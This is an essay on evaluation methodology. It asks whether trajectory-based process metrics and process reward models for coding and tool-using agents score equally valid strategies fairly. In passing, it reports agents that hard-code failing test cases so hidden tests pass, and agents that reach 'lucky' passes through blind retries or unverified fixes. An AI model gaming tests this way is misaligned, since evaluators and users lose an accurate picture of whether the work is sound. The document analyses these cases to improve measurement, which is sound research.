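# Do AI evaluation metrics measure the same thing across different valid solution strategies?

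## Process scores and what it means for them to be invariant

An AI evaluation gives a system a task and applies a grading rule to what it does. If the system answers in a single reply, there is little to grade except the answer. An agent, which is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools, also produces a trajectory, the full record of its actions, tool calls and observations on one attempt. Many evaluations now grade the trajectory as well as the result. Educational testers have studied for decades whether a score means the same thing for different groups of test-takers. Evaluations that grade trajectories raise the same question, but here the groups are solutions that reach the same standard by different methods.

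Suppose a software library that splits search results into pages has a bug. It adds an empty page at the end whenever the number of results is an exact multiple of the page size, so 20 results at 10 per page produce three pages. One agent finds the paging code, writes and runs a short script with 20 results, and gets the third page. It then corrects the line that computes the number of pages and runs the script again. A second agent reads the same code without running it and sees that it divides 20 by 10 and always adds one. It corrects the line, then writes and runs a test, which passes. The two patches are identical, but if the evaluation includes the check "reproduced the bug before editing", the first agent passes it and the second fails.

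There are decent reasons for writing such a check. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), which sets out an engineering process for work with agents, treats bug fixing as causal diagnosis and asks the agent for reproduction steps and, where possible, a failing test before the fix. But there are also reasons to favor reading the code. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) says that for an ambiguous or complex issue, a reproduction test may capture only the surface symptom, whereas tracing the execution path by reasoning can reveal the root cause.

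The best evidence that both routes work comes from *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, kept each agent's software fixed, and varied only its freedom to run code. For two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, the share of bugs repaired differed by an average of 1.25 percentage points between a ban on running project code and unlimited use. The ban is stricter than in the paging example, where the second agent does run a test at the end. None of the differences was statistically significant, although with 100 tasks per comparison the study could formally establish near-equality in only one of its six comparisons. Claude Code ran code to reproduce the bug in 55% of its successful repairs, so a reproduce-first check would fail the other 45%.

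### Outcome metrics and process metrics

An outcome metric is a score that depends only on the final result, such as whether a set of hidden tests passes, while a process metric depends on the steps taken, whatever the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking, where the agent may write "your flight has been booked" at the end of its transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A process metric can be a single rule, like the one about reproducing the bug. It can also come from a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step of a solution, or from an AI judge, a language model that grades the trajectory against a rubric.

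Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, built a process metric around the run-first route. Their plan has four phases: navigate to the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch, and validate with a new test. The score is the geometric mean of three fractions: the share of phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and how far the agent kept to the plan's phases without adding others. The first agent in the paging example would score 1.00. The second skips one phase, so its fractions are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and it would score about 0.83. If it had confirmed the fix by running the project's existing tests instead of writing a new one, its score would drop to about 0.58, because the metric counts existing tests as outside the plan.

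One reason to grade an agent's steps is that hidden tests don't always give enough information about its solution. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, borrow the term equifinality from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes reach the same end. In one of their scenarios, two agents pass every test, but one has hard-coded the failing cases and the other has fixed the general fault. In their formal version, *M* is the outcome metric and φ is the property an evaluator cares about, such as robustness. If two agents can have the same *M* but different φ, then *M* does not identify φ, and the evaluator also needs a measure taken from behaviour. Agents can also pass by luck after a string of blind retries, and *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) adds that a pass/fail label groups together trajectories that support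 different claims about debugging competence.

*Coherence Collapse* (2026) breaks 16,758 trajectories into searching, reading and editing stages. It finds that in 60–69% of the failures of capable models on two common agent frameworks, the agent edited the correct functions but still produced a wrong patch. An outcome metric gives these failures a zero, the same score it gives an agent that never found the file.

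Anthropic nonetheless advises against checking that an agent followed specific steps in a specific order. Its engineers found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and they suggest that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. That is good advice when the output shows everything the evaluator cares about, and even the hard-coded fix would show up in a careful reading of the patch. It helps less when the evaluator wants to know how an agent will behave where tests are expensive or its actions are irreversible. Evaluators will keep using process metrics for this, so they need a way to tell whether a metric scores an unexpected approach fairly.

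### The definition of invariance

Start with the thing the metric is for. A construct is a general attribute that nobody can observe directly and that testers try to measure through items which depend on it; Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives reasoning and coding ability as examples. For a process metric the construct might be the soundness of the repair work. Write *Q* for the quality of a solution on that construct, *G* for the strategy (the general method by which the agent solved the task), and *S* for the score. The metric is invariant across strategies if

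*P*(*S* | *Q*, *G*) = *P*(*S* | *Q*)

for every level of quality and every strategy. In words, the distribution of scores among solutions of a given quality is the same whichever strategy produced them. Once the quality is known, learning the strategy should not change anyone's prediction of the score. The condition is William Meredith's from 1993, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply to comparisons between humans and language models. They treat it as a necessary condition for comparing measurements across populations at all.

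In the paging example, *S* is 1 if the agent passes the reproduction check and 0 if it fails. *Q* is the soundness of the repair, which is equal for the two agents by construction, and *G* is either "run first" or "read first". At the same *Q*, the probability that *S* = 1 is 1 for the run-first repair and 0 for the read-first repair, which is the largest possible violation of invariance.

The equation requires the whole distribution of scores to match across strategies, so equal averages are not enough. Suppose an AI judge gives every sound read-first repair 6 out of 10, but gives half of the sound run-first repairs 4 and the other half 8. Both groups average 6, but with a pass mark of 7, half of the run-first repairs pass and none of the read-first repairs do.

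What a score means also depends on the construct it is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues set out to measure whether agents follow a given plan, and the second agent did follow it less closely, so its 0.83 is correct. The same number can mislead if it is read as a grade for sound engineering, and the study's results give some reason for caution. Compliance was clearly associated with success for two of the four models tested, but the association was not statistically significant for a third. GPT-5 mini's failed attempts were, if anything, more compliant than its successful ones, because it tended to skip reproduction on easier bugs. Each of the four models also consistently fixed a few bugs (4 to 16) without the plan that it had not fixed with it. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then let that test guide its work.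 They warn that memorised solutions could explain some of the successes without the plan.

### A score gap, a quality difference and unequal scoring

Suppose 80% of run-first repairs pass a process check and 60% of read-first repairs do. The 20-point difference is a raw score gap. At first, an evaluator sees only this gap, which has at least two possible explanations.

Perhaps the read-first work is worse. Suppose the check passes 90% of sound repairs and 40% of unsound ones, whichever route produced them. If 80% of run-first repairs are sound but only 40% of read-first repairs are, the pass rates are 80% and 60%. In the testing literature, a real difference in the construct like this is called "impact". The check is invariant here, and an evaluator who "corrected" the gap would hide a real difference in the soundness of the repairs.

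Alternatively, the repairs may be equally good in both groups, but the check may be stricter on one. Suppose 80% of the repairs in each group are sound. The check still passes 90% of sound run-first repairs and 40% of unsound ones, but only 70% and 20% of the corresponding read-first repairs. The pass rates are again 80% for run-first and 60% for read-first. This is differential item functioning (DIF), in which groups matched on the construct have different chances of passing the same test item or rubric check.

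The two pass rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that this problem is general: without some further assumption, an analyst can attribute a group difference to either the construct or the items, and the model will fit the observed responses equally well. Statistical tests for DIF are largely ways of supplying that assumption. The raw gap could also be zero even if the check were harsher on read-first repairs, provided those repairs were better on average. Wallin and Huang also caution that DIF is not the same as unfairness. Deciding whether an item with DIF is unfair requires examining its content and purpose.

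A raw gap in trajectory length between failed and successful attempts can mislead, because hard tasks produce both long trajectories and failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the researchers compared agents on the same task, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. This comparison is weakened by mixing agents of different ability, but it is enough to reject the simple conclusion that long trajectories are bad work and should be scored down.

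DIF can take two forms, which cause different problems. In uniform DIF, the gap is the same at every level of quality, while in non-uniform DIF it changes with quality. The invented figures below are average marks out of 100 from an AI judge.

| Quality of the repair | Run-first | Read-first, uniform DIF | Read-first, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Middling | 70 | 60 | 62 |
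| Strong | 90 | 80 | 70 |

In the uniform case, every read-first repair loses 10 marks. In the non-uniform case, a weak repair loses nothing, a middling one loses 8 and a strong one loses 20, so the penalty is largest for the solutions an evaluator most wants to find. Non-uniform DIF can even change sign, favouring one route among weak solutions and the other among strong ones. The average gap between the routes may then disappear even though hardly any solution gets a fair mark.

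For pass/fail checks, Wallin and Huang define "the same gap" in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. In the notation used here, the groups' log-odds differ by δ + γ*Q*. DIF is uniform when γ is zero and δ is not, and non-uniform when γ is not zero. A check that halves the odds of passing for read-first repairs has uniform DIF, even though it lowers a 50% chance of passing to 33% and a 90% chance only to 82%.

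### Rankings, training data and rewards

Agents habitually favor certain routes, so a check that treats routes unequally penalizes particular models rather than all of them alike. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same framework on different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed measurably on at least two of six workflow features, such as the number of actions or test runs. When one agent's own runs were split in half, the halves differed on at least two features 6.4% of the time. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that habits barely changed with task complexity in the six agents they examined closely, so adding more tasks will not average the penalty away.

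In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored trajectories from eight models and found that some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by process quality instead of pass rate. Such a shift may show which models work well, or it may reflect which solution strategies the metric's designers had in mind, and we cannot tell which from the ranking alone. For example, one of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied solved 78% of its tasks, the second-highest rate, but spent 0.1% of its steps on validation, the lowest share. A metric that rewards validation would rank it last. Whether it deserves that rank depends on whether its unverified patches were sound work or risks that succeeded by luck.

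The effect can compound in training data. Developers often train new models on the trajectories of earlier ones, and Sahoo and colleagues note that several public collections select trajectories by pass rate alone, which admits some that succeeded through a sloppy process. Filtering by process quality could exclude these, but a filter that scores strategies unequally would also change the mix of strategies. Suppose the filter is the check from the example above, which keeps 80% of run-first trajectories and 60% of equally good read-first ones. A pool that began evenly split between the two is 43% read-first after one round. If the next model reproduces that mixture and its developers filter again, the share falls to 36%, and a third round lowers it to 30%.

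A reward acts more directly, since training pushes the model towards whatever earns it. Cherep and colleagues propose turning behavioural measures into training signals, and Badertdinov and Golubev suggest using trajectory features to supervise process reward models. If the reward includes credit for reproducing the bug first, training would encourage a model that reads code well to run a script whether or not the run is useful. Lin and colleagues found that only 48.8% of reproduction runs gave the agent feedback it could act on, and a check that only looks for a run would reward the rest too.

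## How trajectory metrics score an unfamiliar route

A metric that grades an agent's steps needs something to compare them with, and the easiest option is a reference trajectory, a recording of one known solution. The score then measures how closely a new attempt resembles that recording. An unusual route can get full credit or none, depending on how the formula defines resemblance.

For example, the reference for a bug fix might be to search for the code, open the file, edit it and run the test. An agent might instead run the failing test first to see the error, then search, open and edit. The agent follows the run-first habit from the paging example, while the reference happens to record the read-first habit.

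### Matching a single reference

One formula compares the two sequences position by position. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent design, gives it as a simple measure of plan adherence. For an attempt of *T* actions and a plan of *M* actions,

plan adherence = (number of positions at which the two actions are the same) / min(*T*, *M*)

where the count stops at the end of the shorter sequence. In the example no position matches, so the agent scores 0 out of 4, even though it did everything in the plan. Dividing by the shorter length also has an odd effect at the other extreme: an agent that searches and then gives up scores 1 out of 1. A second survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), adopts Xu's stepwise formula but describes plan adherence as the probability that a sequence of actions will complete the task. A reader who took that description literally would conclude that the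 agent in the example had no chance.

A less strict formula allows gaps between matching actions. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the reference, *m*. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a system for agents that follow customer-service-style workflows, scores tool calls this way. In the example, the LCS is search, open, edit, so the score is 3 out of 4.

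Set coverage ignores order altogether. *Earth-Agent* (2025), which tests agents on the analysis of satellite data, defines it as

coverage = (number of different reference tools that the agent used) / (number of different tools in the reference)

and the example scores 4 out of 4. Earth-Agent also uses two formulas that depend on how the reference begins. One is the length of the common prefix, meaning the number of actions that match before the first mismatch, divided by *m*. The other finds the largest *k* for which the first *k* reference actions all appear in order, with gaps allowed, and divides that by *m*.

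The table adds two more attempts. One agent follows the example's route and then runs the test again after the edit. The other skips the search because the bug report names the file.

| Formula | test, search, open, edit | test, search, open, edit, test | open, edit, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position by position | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/3 |
| Common prefix | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| First *k* reference actions in order | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 |
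| Longest common subsequence | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Set coverage | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |

The agent in the last column did nothing wrong, but Earth-Agent's in-order formula gives it zero because the first reference action is missing. The same formula can also penalize two equally sound routes differently, depending on which one the annotator recorded. If the reference were test, search, open, edit and the agent did search, open, edit, test, the LCS score would still be 3/4, but the in-order score would fall from 3/4 to 1/4.

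Papers also use the name "exact match" for different formulas. Suppose an agent does search, list, edit, test, and only the second step differs from the reference. *RS-Claw* (2026), a tool-selection method for remote-sensing agents, counts matching positions and would give 3/4. Earth-Agent uses the common prefix and would give 1/4. *EO-Gym* (2026), another satellite-imagery benchmark, and *GRAFT* (2026), a method for planning tool use, require identical sequences and would give 0.

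Coverage allows the agent to call the reference tools in a different order, but it gives no credit for using other tools. *CostBench* (2025) describes a case where the reference uses tools 1 and 2 while the agent uses tools 3, 4 and 5. Every call was valid, yet the exact-match score is 0 and the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) is 3. Coverage would also be zero. Marking this agent down makes sense in CostBench, which measures whether agents find the cheapest plan, because this plan cost more than the reference. On a benchmark without that purpose, the zero would reflect only the agent's use of different tools.

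A metric's purpose can justify even a strict formula. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on spatial analysis, uses prefix matching to measure how closely they follow a standard operating procedure. If an employer requires a fixed procedure, a different first step is a fault.

Earth-Agent's results show that a model can follow expert solutions more closely than another model and still answer fewer questions correctly. Experts wrote one solution for each of its 248 questions. When the models planned for themselves, GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, with 66.0% against 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But DeepSeek-V3.1 came closer to the expert solutions on every trajectory measure, including coverage, where it scored 78.3% against GPT-5's 68.7%. When a solution approach was added to the prompt, GPT-5's coverage rose to 71.4% while its accuracy fell to 62.4%.

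The researchers interpret DeepSeek-V3.1's closer match as more accurate tool use. It could also mean that GPT-5 more often found another way to the answer, or that it guessed better, since models without tools still got about 37% of the questions right.

EO-Gym's results are similarly hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 used all the reference tools in 36.8% of its attempts on average, compared with 76.0% for a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on trajectories from the same benchmark. They attribute GPT-5.1's low figure to guessing from background knowledge instead of completing the required sequence. That may be right, but GPT-5.1 called at least one tool in all but 5 of its 2,598 attempts, so it almost always gathered at least some evidence. The match rate doesn't show whether it skipped necessary tools or found substitutes. The fine-tuned model would also be expected to score higher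 if it had learned to copy the reference tool choices, whether or not those choices were the best ones.

*GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from the work of mapping professionals, reports closeness to the reference only as a diagnostic, because a task can have many equally valid trajectories. This caution is sensible even though closeness and success had a correlation of 0.99 across the models tested. If most runs take the usual route, a few valid runs scored badly for taking another will hardly change a model's average.

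*Prefix Executability* (2026) raises the same objection to reference matching and instead measures how far an agent gets before its first invalid action. This measure needs no reference and gives full credit to any route that executes, even if the resulting work is poor. A related check in GRAFT accepts any order of tools consistent with their dependencies. When no reference is available, *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) uses an AI judge, which has its own biases.

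Comparing phases of work instead of individual calls reduces some of these problems. Liu and colleagues do this in their plan-compliance score. To score order, they find the largest set of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, then divide its size by the number of phases. Agents can return to an earlier phase without penalty. A new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation afterwards, so an early test can't replace the final one.

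Even so, the choice of phases favors some routes. Compliance averaged 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where agents tended to give up early on writing reproduction tests and instead validated their patches with the project's existing tests. Part of the drop comes from the metric penalizing this change of route.

### Matching several solutions

One remedy is to keep more than one reference. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, lets a benchmark designer list several valid routes for a task, though someone still has to think of them. It selects the route that best fits each run and calculates every reference metric against it, so a run can't be scored for coverage against one route and for order against another.

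In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) instead extract the routes from 2 to 10 successful runs. Their method represents each run as a prefix tree acceptor, a diagram with task states as points and actions as arrows. It then merges the diagrams, so runs that begin the same way share a path until they first differ, and can rejoin later at a common state.

Next, the method looks for dominators. A state *d* dominates a later state *s* if every path from the start to *s* passes through *d*. The states that dominate a successful ending are the essential ones, and a new run's score is

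coverage = (essential states matched in order) / (all essential states) × 100%

The method does not penalize extra steps, but a run normally passes only if it covers every required state and ends in the right final state. In one example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in two of the three recorded runs, so the method treats it as optional. The main window appears in all three, so a new run without it fails.

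This inference depends heavily on the sample. If all three recorded bug fixes reproduce the bug first, the method treats reproduction as essential and fails a sound read-first repair. Replacing one of the recordings with a read-first repair would remove that requirement. The researchers' test can't show how often this would happen because it covered only one synthetic VS Code bug. On that bug, the method learned from three examples and correctly separated 11 passing runs from 14 failing ones.

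More recordings would make a tree of successful runs less likely to omit a sound route. If one sound solution in ten takes a particular route, a tree built from two randomly chosen solutions will omit it 81% of the time, and a tree built from five will omit it 59% of the time. But even with more recordings, a route that is missing from the tree may be either wrong or new. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which also builds prefix trees from agents' runs, cites a 1967 result by Gold that positive examples alone can't identify the process that generated them.

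### How AgentLens scores a run

Sahoo and colleagues adapted this method to coding agents in AgentLens. They started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. All runs used OpenHands, a software framework for coding agents. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. These tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

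A rule-based program first labels the intent of each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The label depends on both the tool and what the agent has already done. For example, reading a source file before any edit is exploration, while rereading a file the agent has edited is verification. To check the scheme, five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 steps. They reached consensus on 96% of the steps, and the program matched that consensus in 93.8% of those cases.

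AgentLens then merges five passing runs on the same task into a prefix tree, always leaving out the run it is about to score. Steps don't have to be identical to share a place in the tree. Two edits to the same function count as equivalent, as do two reads of sufficiently overlapping lines or two similar search commands. The program calculates four signals from the comparison:

- **Structural alignment** is the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the best-matching path the run follows in order, and how many of the run's own steps match that path in any order.
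- **Tree coverage** is the share of all the states in the tree, on every branch, that the run matches.
- **Coherence** measures whether the run moves forward through the stages of work.
- **Temporal similarity** divides the run into thirds and compares the mix of labels in each third with the mix in the tree. It equals 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

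With every signal on a scale from 0 to 100, the first of the two AgentLens formulas is

*f* = 0.20 × structural alignment + 0.15 × tree coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × temporal similarity

The purpose of *f* is to tell passing runs from failing ones. Sahoo and colleagues tried many combinations of weights for it on a separate set of 278 runs from 10 tasks and kept the one that best separated passes from failures.

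Coherence is the only one of the four that doesn't use the tree. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

coherence = (forward moves + confirmations) / (forward moves + confirmations + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

A move from exploration to implementation, for instance, is forward. A move into orchestration is a confirmation, and a move from verification to exploration is a backtrack.

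This formula can favor a route even without a reference. AgentLens labels test runs as verification, and in one Sphinx repair that the paper describes, it gave that label to a check of the bug before the edit. A short run of search, open, edit, test has two forward moves and no backtracks, so its coherence is 1. If the agent also runs the test at the start, to see the error before looking for the code, the step from that test to the search is a backtrack. Coherence is then 2/3, and *f* is 10 points lower. In a longer run, one backtrack would matter less.

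The second formula, *q*, sorts runs into quality tiers:

*q* = 0.25 × path coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stage completeness + 0.12 × workflow similarity + 0.10 × structural alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Path coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the run covers. Stage completeness is the share of the reference's intent stages that the run matches at least once. Workflow similarity applies the same LCS ratio to the two sequences of labels. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so every passing run gets 10 points from this component.

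Adding routes to the reference tree makes *q* more lenient towards those routes, but it lowers the coverage term in *f* for any run that takes just one of them. The merged tree for one Matplotlib task has 359 states, while the reference solution takes 9 steps. A run that reproduced those 9 steps exactly would cover all of that path but only 2.5% of the tree.

A passing run is Ideal if *q* is at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. The cutoff of 70 is a reporting convention. On the 278 pilot runs, a threshold of 46.4 on *f* best separated passes from failures, and Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up to 47 and applied it to *q*. This is questionable because the two formulas weight different things, so a given score need not mean the same on both scales.

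A small difference in path coverage can change a run's tier, as an invented example shows. Suppose a passing run has a coherence of 0.6, a stage completeness of 0.67, a workflow similarity of 0.4 and a structural alignment of 20. These contribute 15, 12.1, 4.8 and 2 points, and the outcome adds 10, for a total of 43.9. Covering 20% of the best-matching path would raise *q* to 48.9 and make the run Solid, while covering 10% would raise it to only 46.4 and make the run Lucky. The Lucky run may have skipped useful work, or it may have fixed the bug by a route that shares fewer steps with the reference.

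### Lucky passes and atypical passes

Of the 1,136 passing runs, AgentLens placed 229 in the Ideal tier, 785 in the Solid tier and 122 (10.7%) in the Lucky tier. An automatic decision tree then divided the lucky passes into five categories.

| Category | Runs | Mean length in steps | Mean wasted steps | Runs with some verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
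| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 35.6 | 19.6 | 25 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Divergent-but-valid | 15 | 15.5 | 0.7 | 13 |

Most of these runs do look weak. One GPT-4.1 run on a Django bug would be hard to defend as an alternative strategy. It made its one-line fix early and passed the relevant tests at step 43, but then kept exploring for another 57 steps, using 2.6 million tokens in total.

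Sahoo and colleagues regard the 15 divergent-but-valid runs as the least concerning category and say that their low scores partly reflect gaps in the reference. The clearest case is GPT-5.2-Codex's Sphinx repair. The agent found the file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, confirmed it, changed the order in which the program applied its filters, and tested the result. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as a complete cycle of work, but it scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the reference.

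The decision tree labels a run divergent-but-valid when it finds no signs of the other four categories, so the label doesn't mean that someone has checked the solution and found it sound. "Valid" means only that the patch passed the tests. The category includes a Pylint repair in which Claude Opus 4.6 edited two functions in a way the reference did not, but never ran a test. Some of the repair's low score came from taking another route and some from skipping verification.

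The other categories may also contain valid alternatives. A main sign of an incomplete implementation is low coverage of the reference's implementation steps, and the 41 runs in that category covered 16.7% of the reference on average. Either a partial fix or a complete fix in a different place would produce such a figure. Similarly, AgentLens counts a step as unnecessary exploration when the agent inspects files outside the known solutions. Fifteen is therefore a poor estimate of how many sound but unusual runs ended up in the Lucky tier, and the true number could be higher or lower.

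If one accepts the category as it stands, removing its 15 runs lowers the share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%. The order of the eight models by lucky rate doesn't change. Claude Opus 4.6 produced five of the 15 runs, and its rate falls from 18.7% to 16.0%, while the rates of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stay the same.

A much larger group of unusual runs fell outside the Lucky tier. Sahoo and colleagues describe about 53% of all passing runs as "efficient-but-atypical". These runs were coherent (0.80 to 1.0) and their stages came at about the expected times, but their structural alignment was only 0.30 to 0.55. A metric based on alignment alone would have rated them weak. The combined score put them between 55 and 72, mostly in the Solid tier, and the researchers count this result as a success for combining several signals.

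AgentLens treats only about 18% of passing runs as model solutions, which it calls principled solvers. Atypical runs outnumber them by about three to one, so "atypical" here means unlike the reference tree rather than rare. The two groups have similar coherence and timing, but the principled solvers score higher, at 75 to 95, so most of the gap must come from resemblance to the reference. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using the tiers to select training data, but a developer who kept only Ideal runs would discard most of the atypical ones. Judging whether those runs are worse work requires evidence from outside the metric.

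### Limits of the design

Sahoo and colleagues test *f* by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. On the 1,815 runs, *f* reaches 0.766, where 0.5 is chance, so it contains information about success. But this result is little evidence of whether *f* treats routes equally. Weights tuned to predict passing will favor whatever most passing runs have in common, and a rare route contributes too few runs to change the result. A metric could score every run on that route too low and still have a good AUROC.

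The pilot data also provide only weak evidence for merging five runs into the tree. Merging two runs gave an AUROC of 0.749 and merging five gave 0.777, but merging three or four did worse than merging two (0.697 and 0.670), and the standard deviations were all above 0.2. Some of the larger trees also exceeded the program's size limits, so the figure for five covers only 31 of the 41 samples that the figure for two covers. The better argument for five is that a larger tree has room for more routes.

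A simpler method, which compares a run with each available passing run and keeps the best match, predicted passing slightly better than the tree, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.766. The researchers prefer the tree because it can show where a run left the known solutions, while the best match gives only a number. But the best match is appealing for scoring an unusual route because it requires only one similar run in the pool. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging runs into a tree, because the simpler method could draw on all the passing runs while each tree contained only five.

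The most direct evidence that familiarity raises scores comes from a test in which Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees without any runs by the model they were scoring. The average quality score fell for seven of the eight models, by as much as 3.8 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.7 for GPT-4o, and stayed the same for GPT-4.1. The mean change was about 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Opus 4.5 in first place, but the overall ranking was mostly stable. The effect is small, though 2 points is close to the difference between Solid and Lucky in the invented example above.

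This matters for any agent that the reference set doesn't represent. All the runs came from OpenHands, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that other frameworks may need new labeling rules before their scores are comparable. The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two Codex versions of GPT-5, three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their developers have since released newer ones. If a newer model solves these tasks in a way that none of the eight did, AgentLens will compare its solutions with a tree of theirs and lower its score for every step they didn't take.

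## How reward models and AI judges score unfamiliar reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually from 0 to 1, based on the problem and the steps so far. It needs no reference trajectory, so in principle it could give the highest score to steps from a method that nobody has recorded. But it is trained on labeled examples, and the way developers produce those labels can favor some methods over others.

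### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

In PRM800K, a 2023 dataset of math solutions, human raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A rater who understands an unusual method can mark its steps correct, but human labeling is expensive. Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, used a language model to label the steps instead, and many later process reward models (PRMs) have copied its approach.

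Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, set out how the automatic method works. Cut a solution off after some step and ask a model, called the completer, to finish it *k* times. The value of the step is

*c* = (continuations that reach the right answer) / *k*

Suppose the task is to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99. One solution starts with the formula for an arithmetic series, and another starts by drawing the numbers as L-shaped layers that form a 50-by-50 square. Both first steps are sound and both lead to 2,500. If the completer finishes the formula method in 8 of 8 tries but the square method in only 1 of 8, the first steps are labeled 1.0 and 0.125. Ding and colleagues point out that a PRM trained on such labels learns to predict how likely the completer is to reach the answer from a given step, which can differ a lot from whether the step is correct.

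Developers often turn the value into a yes-or-no label and count a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. This rule would label the square method correct here, but only by luck. If the completer's true chance of success is 1 in 8, there is a 34% chance that all eight tries will fail and the step will be labeled wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns of this error. Sixteen tries would cut the risk to 12%, but sampling takes a lot of compute. The same paper used about 23,040 GPU-hours to sample eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps.

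*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that the yes-or-no rule is too generous. In its account, when very few continuations succeed, the step is usually wrong and the completer happened to fix it later, so labeling the step "correct" harms training. That may well be true of most such steps, but the first step of the square method would also have very few successful continuations, and the success count doesn't distinguish it from a mistake.

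Ding and colleagues compared sampled labels with human ones on 3,400 solutions, using four completers. The sampled labels tended to place errors too early on questions that the completer seldom solved. To correct for this, the researchers divide the value of certain steps by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves the odd-number problem 80% of the time, the two labels become 1.0 and 0.16. The correction makes strong and weak completers more comparable, but it uses the same divisor for every method on a question, so most of the gap between methods remains.

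Their procedure partly protects unusual solutions that succeed. If a solution reaches the right answer on a question the model usually solves, the procedure counts every step as correct without sampling. But the same model writes the solutions and completes them, so a method it can rarely finish will rarely appear among the successes.

### From step scores to a score for the whole solution

To rank solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work typically takes the minimum. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the scores instead. It treats each score as the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps were, so the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Other developers take the mean.

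| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.767 |
| nine steps at 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the step that scored 0.5 is sound but of a kind that was rare in the PRM's training data, the product and the minimum both lower the solution's score by over 40%, while the mean lowers it by 15%. The product also penalizes length. The nine-step solution scores below the one with the 0.5 step, even though each of its steps scores 0.9. That penalty is right if each step really has a 10% chance of being wrong. But if 0.9 is just the highest score the PRM usually gives, the product unfairly lowers the scores of methods that take more steps to write down.

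How much a low score for an unusual solution matters depends on how the developer uses the score. In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes *N* solutions and the process reward model picks the one with the highest score. Passing over a correct but unusual solution doesn't reduce accuracy if the reward model picks a familiar one that is also correct, but it does if all the familiar solutions are wrong. Guided beam search is riskier because it scores partial solutions and drops the weak ones, so it can discard an unusual approach after the first step, before the model has finished the solution.

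### Six patterns of reasoning

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PRMs handle some kinds of reasoning better than others. The researchers started with math solutions that had reached the right answer and in which GPT-4o had approved every step. GPT-4o then planted an error in one of six kinds of step, and the researchers kept 2,995 of the flawed solutions. Their score combines how well a PRM recognizes correct steps with how well it recognizes wrong ones. Random guessing would score 50.

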